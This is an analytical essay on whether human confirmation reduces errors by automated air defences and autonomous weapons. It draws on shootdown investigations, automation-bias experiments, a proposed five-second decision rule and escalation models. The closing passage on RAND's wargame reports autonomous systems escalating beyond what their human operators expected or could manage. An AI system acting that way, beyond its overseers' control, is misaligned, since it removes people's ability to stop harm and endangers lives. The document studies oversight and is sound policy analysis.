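Even the force that launched a drone may lack the data to count its errors if the drone cuts its own link. Geneva Call's guidelines recommend that units store the video, telemetry and commands from every mission, which would be enough to start counting. But a drone in "Terminator mode" sends nothing back, and it normally destroys its own recording when it attacks.

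## What accident investigations found

Accident investigations can show what the sensors measured, what the crew believed and how long anyone had to decide, all of which published success rates leave out. Of seven cases between 1987 and 2024, two involved ships that failed to fire at real missiles, and five involved air defences that fired at an airliner or a friendly aircraft. The two failures to fire are the best historical evidence for authorising fire in advance. The five mistaken firings are weaker evidence against it than they may seem, because in most of them a person chose to fire.

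### Defences that were not ready

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 of the crew. The crew knew about the aircraft well before it attacked but did not realise it had fired until a lookout saw a missile just before it hit. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, blamed the captain, Glenn Brindel, and his watch officers for not getting the ship's defences ready.

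If a crew's radar detects a subsonic missile like the Exocet at the horizon, they have time to decide whether to fire, so speed was not the main problem. But an operator can only approve a shot at a missile he has noticed, and a gun in automatic mode can fire whether or not he has noticed it. Automatic mode might still not have saved *Stark*, because if the gun's radar never detected the missiles, the gun could not have fired at them in either mode.

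Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, hit the Israeli corvette INS *Hanit* with a missile off Beirut on 14 July 2006, killing four sailors. The ship's missile defences were off because the navy did not expect Hezbollah to have such a weapon. A rule requiring human confirmation did not cause the loss, and permission to fire automatically would have prevented it only if the crew had switched the defences on while expecting no attack. To protect itself against such surprises, a navy has to leave automatic fire on by default, even when its own aircraft are nearby.

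The attack on *Stark* also changed how American crews treated aircraft that came near them. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), commanders in the Gulf received revised rules, which emphasised that they did not have to wait to be fired on before responding. One of those commanders shot down the Iran Air airliner less than 14 months after the attack on *Stark*.

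### Accurate data and a false report

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which had the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. Investigators reconstructed the seven minutes after takeoff from the ship's data tapes.

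| Time (GMT) | What the ship's systems recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | Treated it as "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | A civil identification code | Reported a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| 06:51 | The aircraft 28 miles away | Told headquarters they would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers held his fire |
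| 06:53:45 | About 15 miles away, still climbing | Began, moments later, to report that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 9 miles away, above 13,000 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away at 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board |

Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, but he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

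The military code may have come from another aircraft. The operator had set his equipment to receive replies from the area around the airfield, and it stayed on that area as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Once he had announced an F-14, hardly anyone in the control room questioned the identification.

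The report that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain, because the operator's own console showed it climbing. A Navy medical team suggested that stress and expectation had led him to reject information that did not fit an attack. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the altitude on his own console. The ship's large shared screens couldn't show altitude in real time, so the crew had to look away from them to a small readout to check it.

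Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive. Crowe believed Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft the same way even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, as long as it might still be hostile.

If Crowe was right, the classification rule did more harm than the misreading. Standing instructions required ships to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The airliner's crew could get that label removed only by showing that the aircraft was harmless, over radio channels they may not have been monitoring. Crist said he would have the instruction corrected.

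Rogers personally approved the shot, so human confirmation did not prevent this loss. An automatic system might have spared the airliner, depending on its threshold for firing. One rule in the ship's computer labelled unknown aircraft as assumed enemies if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. Flight 655 was flying at 383 knots and never rose above 13,500 feet, so a weapon that fired only on that rule would not have fired at it. But a weapon set to fire at any "assumed enemy" that came within 20 miles and did not answer would have fired about a minute and a half before Rogers did. He had waited because the ship detected none of the radar signals he would expect from an attacking fighter.

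The tapes also showed that the first official account was wrong. Crowe had told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the chief investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that it was climbing, inside the corridor, at 400 to 475 miles an hour. Without the recordings, the public record might have relied on the crew's memory.

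### A friendly aircraft that met the criteria

The US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the aircraft.

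The inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters by radio through another battery. The battery crew also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft were using.

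These failures were fatal because the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit an aircraft descending to land. The criteria were this broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

A person who only checked that the track met the criteria would have fired, and that seems to be what happened. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

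### An order that fired a missile by accident

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, investigated both shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

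Interference between radars created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own radar, and found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

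This is the clearest of the seven cases in which a system fired without anyone intending that shot. In semi-automatic mode, the crew would have had a chance to question the track before the launch, though they might not have rejected it, since they had learned to believe what the system reported. The safeguard failed because it controlled the launchers rather than the decision to fire, and the officer either did not know or had forgotten what making the launchers ready would do.

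An Army board wanted to reprimand him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and a case of hindsight bias, because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley had warned the Army about such accidents in a 1992 paper.

Hawley traces the problem to the design of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles, which would have intercepted them at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, but its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one.

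The Army general who asked for the study described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley would still keep automatic fire, because he thinks that defence against a large ballistic missile attack requires it and that operators who supervise too closely during such an attack could also do harm.

The Patriot record in Iraq supports him on both points. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. Patriot engaged all nine, and none did any damage. The board also found that crews had run the system largely automatically, a method suited to heavy missile attacks, although there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

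Patriot wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 friendly flights, a rate of about 1 in 20,000. But because friendly flights far outnumbered the nine real missiles, this small error rate still meant that two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

The board recommended more operator control, but human control did not rule out mistakes either. In the same war, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so any harm the restriction might have caused never became visible.

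### An operator who did not wait

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at US forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. According to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), the aircraft had been in the air for about five minutes, and the military had cleared its departure.

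Iran's investigators found that the crew had not properly aligned its direction system after the unit's recent move to a new position. This made every bearing wrong by 107 degrees, a figure Iran later changed to 105. A Canadian government team calculated that the error would have made the airliner seem to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, when it was coming from the southeast, where the airport was.

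The operator reported a threat to his command and got no answer. He then fired, although Iranian procedure forbade units to fire without an order. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) describes the Iranian report's account as a chain of mistakes that could have been broken at several points. For instance, the operator would not have fired if he had recognised the plane as an airliner.

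In its *Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, Canada's Forensic Team called Iran's explanation incomplete. It thought someone should have noticed such a large misalignment during the roughly six hours the unit had been in place. *Command and Control Failures*, another part of the Canadian analysis, points out that a military coordination centre had access to the civil radar picture and the details of the flight. Iran has not shown whether anyone passed this information to the unit. In its account, Iran concentrated on one operator and said little about the officers who kept the airport open and were responsible for supervising him.

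Waiting for a second person's approval, as the rule required, might well have prevented this loss, but nothing on the launcher enforced the rule. An electronic lock that required a code from command would have stopped the operator, but it would also have stopped him from firing at a real attacker whenever the radio link failed. The Air Force's restriction created the same problem for Patriot.

### Friendly jets mistaken for missiles

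The most recent of these investigations concerns the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The jet came from the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which the cruiser was protecting. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the carrier group had been in the Red Sea for seven days. The group had launched its first strike on Houthi targets in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected.

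The cruiser's crew mistook two returning jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The two aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed close enough to shake the other jet, then fell into the sea. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw the danger too late for the call to help.

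In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". The last phrase means that people who might have doubted the captain's decision did not press their doubts hard enough. The 152-page investigation also described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Naval officials said the accident was preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

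The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubiratã Online. If someone's hesitation stopped that shot, this is the only loss in these seven cases that human confirmation can be said to have prevented. A system authorised to fire at anything it classed as an incoming missile would not have paused before firing.

### What a second look can correct

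The investigations usually found more than one cause. Sorting the causes by type makes it clearer which ones a person could have corrected at the moment of firing.

| Type of cause | Where it appeared | What a person confirming the shot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and identification equipment | The stray code on *Vincennes*, the Tornado's silent transponder, the false missile track in Iraq, the misaligned unit near Tehran | Little, without a second source of information |
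| Classification rule | "Assumed enemy" for every track from Iran, and the broad missile criteria in Patriot | Overrule it, given time and a reason for doubt |
| Interface | Altitude missing from the large screens on *Vincennes*, and launchers that fired once they were ready | Make the mistake that the design invites |
| Training | Patriot crews taught to trust the system, and *Gettysburg*'s lack of practice with its carrier group | Little, because the person confirming has the same training |
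| Command and communication | The isolated Patriot battery, the unanswered report near Tehran, and the unready defences on *Stark* and *Hanit* | Ask someone better informed, if anyone answers |

Confirmation is most useful when the person confirming has information that the system lacks. On *Vincennes*, the advising officer repeated what an operator had told him, so his approval added no independent check. The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had correctly measured that the same aircraft was climbing. The crew of the Patriot battery in Kuwait had no direct link to information about the wider airspace, and the operator near Tehran apparently did not know that the airliner had left the airport. A timely call from someone with the civil flight list would have helped more than another person looking at the same screen.

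Some of what investigators call human error starts with the people who design and buy the equipment. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases to argue that flaws in software development and military purchasing contribute to accidents. It also notes that the Navy first blamed the crew of the destroyer USS *John McCain* for a collision in 2017, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. The organisation that investigates an accident often also trained the crew and bought the weapon, which gives it a reason to blame the operator. The British inquiry into the Tornado deserves some extra trust because it found fault with the RAF's own aircraft and instructions as well as with an ally's battery.

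### The engagements that nobody investigated

Only one of the five wrong engagements, the F/A-18 in 2003, clearly happened because a system fired without anyone intending the shot. This does not show that automatic fire is safer than leaving the decision to people, because crews may use automatic modes far less often, or only where there are few friendly aircraft. Even the Patriot figures cover only one month of one war, and two accidents are too few to calculate a precise rate.

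Accident reports leave out most of the encounters that people handled correctly. The *Vincennes* report includes some only because investigators wanted background on the shootdown of Flight 655. In the month before it, US forces in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The day before the shootdown, USS *Halsey* warned away an Iranian F-14.

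## Experiments on people who supervise automated weapons

Researchers can find out how often a person who has to confirm a shot would catch a mistake by planting mistakes in an experiment and counting how many people notice. Psychologists have done this since the 1990s to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. When a person supervises a weapon, a commission error can cause it to fire when it shouldn't, and an omission error can keep it from firing when it should.

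### Students and pilots with an automated aid

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who operated a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that told them when to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

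Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught the mistakes by checking the gauges or map. Overall, the aid still helped students respond correctly to more of the 100 events, with an average of 88.67 compared with 83.68 without it.

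However, the aid alone would have scored 88, so adding a person improved the result by less than one event in a hundred. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve failures, but they also got about five events wrong that the aid had handled correctly. If every error counts the same, a human supervisor adds little. The benefit is greater if wrong shots matter most, because the students refused about a third of the wrong instructions, all of which a fully automatic system would have carried out.

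Blind trust does not explain the errors. The students thought the aid reported about 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%.

In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the same task alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Neither did telling the students that they must verify every instruction, or adding the word "Verify" to each message. Teaching them about automation bias reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. The second student looked at the same screen as the first and had multiplication problems to solve, so the result is weak evidence of whether a second person with separate information would help.

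Students in a laboratory may not care enough, so Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and tried to make some of them feel accountable for their performance. The attempt had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The pilots also tended to remember cues they expected but that had not been there. A supervisor's account of why a target looked hostile is therefore weak evidence, as it was after the *Vincennes* shootdown.

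### Choosing a missile on a computer's advice

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, studied a task closer to real weapons. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, and it expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to decide which missile to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a paper version of the display on 64 engineering students. Each student chose a missile twice, once with a computer's ranking of the missiles and once without. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because they had intelligence the software could not take into account.

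The ranking made the students faster but no more accurate overall. When the ranking was wrong, they chose the wrong missile significantly more often than when it was right (p = .024). With only two choices per student, the experiment cannot provide a reliable error rate.

Cummings and Guerlain responded by removing the ranking from the design. The computer would still work out which missiles could reach the target in time, but the operator would choose among them without a suggestion. This is sensible when the operator has minutes to decide, but much less so for a gun used as a last line of defence, because students without a recommendation took longer to choose.

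*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, reports a later strike-planning experiment. People used the software's automation more often when they were short of time, but their general approach to the problem did not change significantly.

### Approval and veto

Approval by a human in the loop and a veto by a human on the loop are neighbouring levels on the ten-step scale of automation that Cummings and Guerlain used. The two designs give the same result if the operator always pays attention and has enough time, but different results when the operator is busy, confused or asleep.

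If an operator is occupied elsewhere during one alert in ten, the approval design lets one real attacker in ten through this layer of the defence without a shot, while the veto design fires on one false alert in ten without anyone having checked it. The approval design therefore does more harm in open war, when nearly every alert is correct, and the veto design is more dangerous in a crisis, when most alerts may be false. If the operator approves everything out of habit, the approval design delays each shot without adding a check.

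Experiments with simulated drones have not settled whether the approval design or the veto design works better. Ruff and colleagues (2002) asked single operators to control several remote vehicles in a search for targets. The approval design clearly outperformed both the veto design and manual control. In another experiment, one operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set of targets under time pressure. The veto design did best on several measures, but not all. The tasks differed, and a comparison that rewards speed tends to favour the veto design.

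### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

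People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The figures for familiarity with AI alone were 19%, 29% and 22%, in the same order. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to beginners' overconfidence, arguing that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while people who know a little trust it too much.

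The percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance better than error. The curve is also uncertain at the end for people who knew most about AI, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about it correctly. A more serious problem is that the participants could hardly do the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, and guessing would have given 2.5. Trained operators might become less accurate by taking advice, a risk that people who are guessing don't face.

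Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials where the advice was correct, which were about half of the total. For trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated the rate at about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

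Kahn and colleagues report that both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they treat this as a sign of distrust. That is probably a misreading, because the figure seems to count cadets who had the right answer from the start and had no reason to change it. The calculation includes 516 of the cadets' trials, nearly all of the roughly 520 easier trials in which they should have had AI advice.

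The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers said that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when they said that this was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

This is encouraging for training, but the comparison cannot show that West Point's training caused the gap, because the public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and cadets differ from other students in many ways. Cadets are also future officers without years of service, and the researchers scripted the advice labelled "AI". Participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice, which probably made it easier to disagree, whereas an operator confirming a shot usually sees the computer's label first.

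### Two hundred correct alerts and one mistake

Wrong advice was common in all these experiments. Half of the advice about aircraft was wrong, as were about 6% of the instructions from Skitka's aid. A good classifier in open war would make far fewer mistakes, which may make each one harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

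A supervisor might see 200 correct alerts and then a wrong one, with five seconds for each. If the alerts come back to back, the supervisor must concentrate for almost 17 minutes without a break. If they come once a day, the sequence lasts more than six months, and the supervisor has nothing to do for nearly all of it. Attention suffers in both cases. The 200 correct alerts also give the supervisor good reason to relax, although they are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%.

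Suppose the supervisor nevertheless checks every alert, spots 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly doubts 2% of the correct ones. Over the 201 alerts, this supervisor will on average doubt four real attackers and 0.9 harmless objects. An object that the supervisor doubts is therefore still 82% likely to be hostile.

Holding fire whenever in doubt would prevent 0.9 wrong engagements but cause four missed ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong engagement is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a missed one. If the supervisor catches only a third of wrong alerts, as Skitka's students did, a wrong engagement has to be 12 times as bad. A supervisor who learns from experience will also find that most doubts were mistaken, and may stop acting on them.

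The same supervisor is far more useful in a crisis. With 200 false alerts and 20 real ones, the supervisor prevents 180 wrong engagements and on average doubts fewer than one real attacker. Human confirmation therefore helps most when the machine is often wrong, provided the supervisor keeps checking.

People start to ignore alarms when false ones are frequent. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) note in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors in a Simulated Drone Collision* that false alarms and misses affected people differently in earlier research. Roughly, false alarms make people slower to act on an alert, while misses make them less willing to assume they are safe when there is no alert. A crew that has seen dozens of false alerts in a week may therefore veto the real one.

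### A legal minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to become even minimally aware of a situation, and that they gain little from having more than about seven. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) and a Canadian defence report on combat identification by Bryant and Smith (2011). The driving result is a weak basis for a rule about weapons, because a driver who looks up sees a familiar kind of scene, while an operator may see only a symbol on a radar screen.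 None of the experiments described here compared a five-second window with a shorter or longer one.

Liebhaber and Feher found that air-defence personnel typically check 6 to 13 cues when they assess an aircraft, which would leave an operator with five seconds less than a second for each. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to compare three features in one picture, and even without a time limit they were wrong in almost a quarter of practice rounds. Five seconds is probably enough to check one prepared fact, such as whether the object is inside a closed sector or matches a civil flight plan. An operator who has already followed the track for several minutes may also need only a glance. How early the operator first sees the track may therefore matter more than how long the final window lasts.

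More time does not guarantee a better decision. ARI says crews in the 2003 Patriot accidents had ten seconds or less to decide, but the British inquiry into one of them, the Tornado shootdown, put the time at about a minute, and that crew still fired.

The proposal is also unclear about what happens if the operator does nothing for five seconds. ARI says the proposal would make semi-autonomous operation the norm, which implies the weapon waits for approval. But a "decision window before autonomous lethal engagement" could equally mean the weapon fires when the window closes. Under the US definitions, a weapon that did this would still be an autonomous weapon system. Congress would also have to say whether an operator facing ten simultaneous targets gets five seconds for each or five seconds in total.

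The exemption removes most of the cases in which a five-second delay could lose a ship. The rule would then mainly affect weapons that attack, such as drones that search an area for targets. Those drones are most useful where jamming has cut the radio link, so no operator could use the five seconds. Armies would need a waiver for the very missions that ARI calls the strongest case for autonomy. If commanders got waivers routinely, the law would mostly require them to report what they were doing. That would still be useful, since governments now disclose very little about it.

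ARI calls the five seconds a minimum, not a guarantee of good oversight. The rule would stop the most extreme rubber-stamping, in which an operator gets one or two seconds. But it could do harm if officials treated five seconds as proof that a human had really decided.

### What officers and the public say

Surveys of military attitudes suggest cautious interest in AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow shows that some military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armed forces should use and oversee it. The cadets in their own study gave similar answers. The table shows net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

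| Statement | Cadets (2025) | Comparable public (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +88 | +73 |
| AI is exciting | +80 | +62 |
| AI is more accurate than humans | −7 | +27 |
| AI is sinister | −33 | +7 |

So the cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public but less convinced of its accuracy, which is a good combination in someone who has to check it. However, the questions were about AI in general, so the answers may not reflect views on particular weapons. A cadet who finds AI exciting may still oppose a weapon that selects its own targets.

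Answers to survey questions about weapons depend heavily on wording. People may accept an autonomous weapon if they are told that an enemy already has one or that it would protect their own soldiers, but reject it if the question mentions civilians. A percentage for or against "killer robots" therefore means little without the exact scenario. To measure the effect of mentioning an enemy's weapon, researchers would have to ask two randomly assigned groups otherwise identical questions and mention that weapon to only one group.

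Attitudes also do not reliably predict what people do at a console. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated their aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. In the West Point experiment, people's general beliefs about AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. Even an accurate survey of officers would show only what they think they would accept, not whether they would notice a mistake or whether the weapon was safe.

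### Better supervisors, or none

One response to these results is to improve supervision. Training about automation bias cut commission errors by about a third in Skitka's experiment, and the cadets did better than the public. Cummings and Guerlain changed their display when they found that a ranking could mislead people. Exercises could address the problem of rare errors directly by including many more false alerts, which the Patriot crews of 2003 had little practice handling.

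These improvements have limits. The same training did not reduce omission errors, and on-screen warnings had no measurable effect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Crews also have to maintain their skills for years between real attacks.

Critics of human confirmation argue that if supervisors catch few mistakes and sometimes stop correct shots, armed forces should remove them and work on better sensors and narrower conditions for firing instead. Skitka's totals partly support this, because people with the aid scored hardly better than the aid would have alone. The argument is strong for a gun that fires only at fast missiles over open sea, where mistakes are rare and delay is dangerous.

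Opponents of autonomous weapons can use the same evidence to argue that armed forces should not deploy the weapon at all. If it makes too many mistakes to fire by itself, and its supervisor cannot catch them in time, adding the supervisor does not make it safe. This is the better argument where civilians are nearby or soldiers may surrender. A supervisor with five seconds and no independent information might stop only a few mistakes there, and removing the supervisor would let them all through.

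## Wargames and models of escalation between automated forces

A navy can replay recorded traffic to estimate how often its own automatic defences would fire at something harmless. It can't test how an enemy's automatic weapons would respond to those shots, because the enemy keeps the weapons' settings secret. If both sides have authorised fire in advance, a shot from one system can trigger the other to fire back, which can trigger the first again.

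Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait, and each has authorised its ships to fire back automatically when attacked. A sensor fault makes one ship's system report an attack by a rival patrol boat, and the ship fires a missile at the boat. The boat's system detects the missile, traces it to the ship and fires back, so the ship's system now detects a real attack. After the first shot, both systems are classifying correctly, so a more accurate classifier would not end the exchange. Someone would have to know that the first shot was a mistake, which the sensors cannot detect.

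If each reply takes 20 seconds, the two sides fire seven times in two minutes, probably before either admiral has reached the other by telephone. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), argues that fighting at this speed could leave leaders no time to exchange signals or look for a way to de-escalate. He also warns that if a government holds its fire to show restraint, a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might use the lull to attack. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists such "flash wars" among the dangers that writers on military AI expect.

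### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that each side has one system, and that each system has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of firing at the other side by mistake. These numbers are invented. Over a year there are 730 chances for a mistake, so the probability of at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{730} \approx 7\%$$

The chance of an exchange of fire is this 7% multiplied by the chance that the other side responds. If the response is automatic, the second chance is 1 and the result stays at 7%. If a person checks first and shoots back only one time in ten, the result falls to 0.7%.

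The result also depends on which side has a person checking, and whether that person checks only before returning fire or before every shot. In the table, a person who checks before every shot is assumed to also stop nine in ten of that side's own mistakes.

| Who has a person check | Chance of an exchange in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 7% |
| One side, before returning fire | 4% |
| Both sides, before returning fire | 0.7% |
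| One side, before every shot | 0.7% |
| Both sides, before every shot | 0.07% |

One side can therefore cut the risk by nine-tenths even if its rival checks nothing. An exchange needs a shot from each side, so a side that checks all its shots can interrupt it no matter who makes the first mistake. This fits the conclusion of a wargame on unmanned systems that Tom Shugart ran for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to Breaking Defense, the expert participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and unmanned vessels even if China rejected the rules or agreed to them and then broke them. The model leaves out the danger that a side that waits to check will lose a ship if the attack is real.

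The one-in-ten figure is probably optimistic. The students in Skitka's experiment refused only about a third of their aid's wrong instructions. If officers likewise returned fire after two-thirds of accidental shots, the yearly risk with both sides checking would be nearly 5% instead of 0.7%. The officers' task would also be harder in one respect. The students could find the right answer on their own gauges, but an officer with a real missile approaching needs to learn what the other side intended, perhaps through a call from the other navy.

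The daily risk would also rise in a crisis, because crews switch more systems to automatic and may lower their thresholds. Most alarms at such a time may be false, even with an accurate classifier. If the chance of a mistaken shot rose to 1 in 100 per day for each side, the chance of at least one during a two-week crisis would be about 25%, more than in three ordinary years combined.

Whether an exchange grows depends on how many shots each side fires for every shot it receives. Call these averages r₁ and r₂. The exchange tends to die out if

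$$r_1 \times r_2 < 1$$

If both sides fire two shots for each one they receive, and each reply takes ten seconds, the tenth reply consists of 1,024 shots and comes 100 seconds after the first mistaken shot. If one side instead fires one shot for every four it receives, the number of shots halves with each pair of replies, and the exchange soon stops. A cap on the number of engagements would end the exchange regardless of how many shots each side fires on average in reply.

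### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Yuna Wong, the report's first author, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all four had autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

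RAND reported that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in this game. Wong said the machines escalated in ways that the humans did not expect and could not manage. The fighting went on until people died, although the team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy only each other without anybody caring much. Wong said the deaths changed the game.

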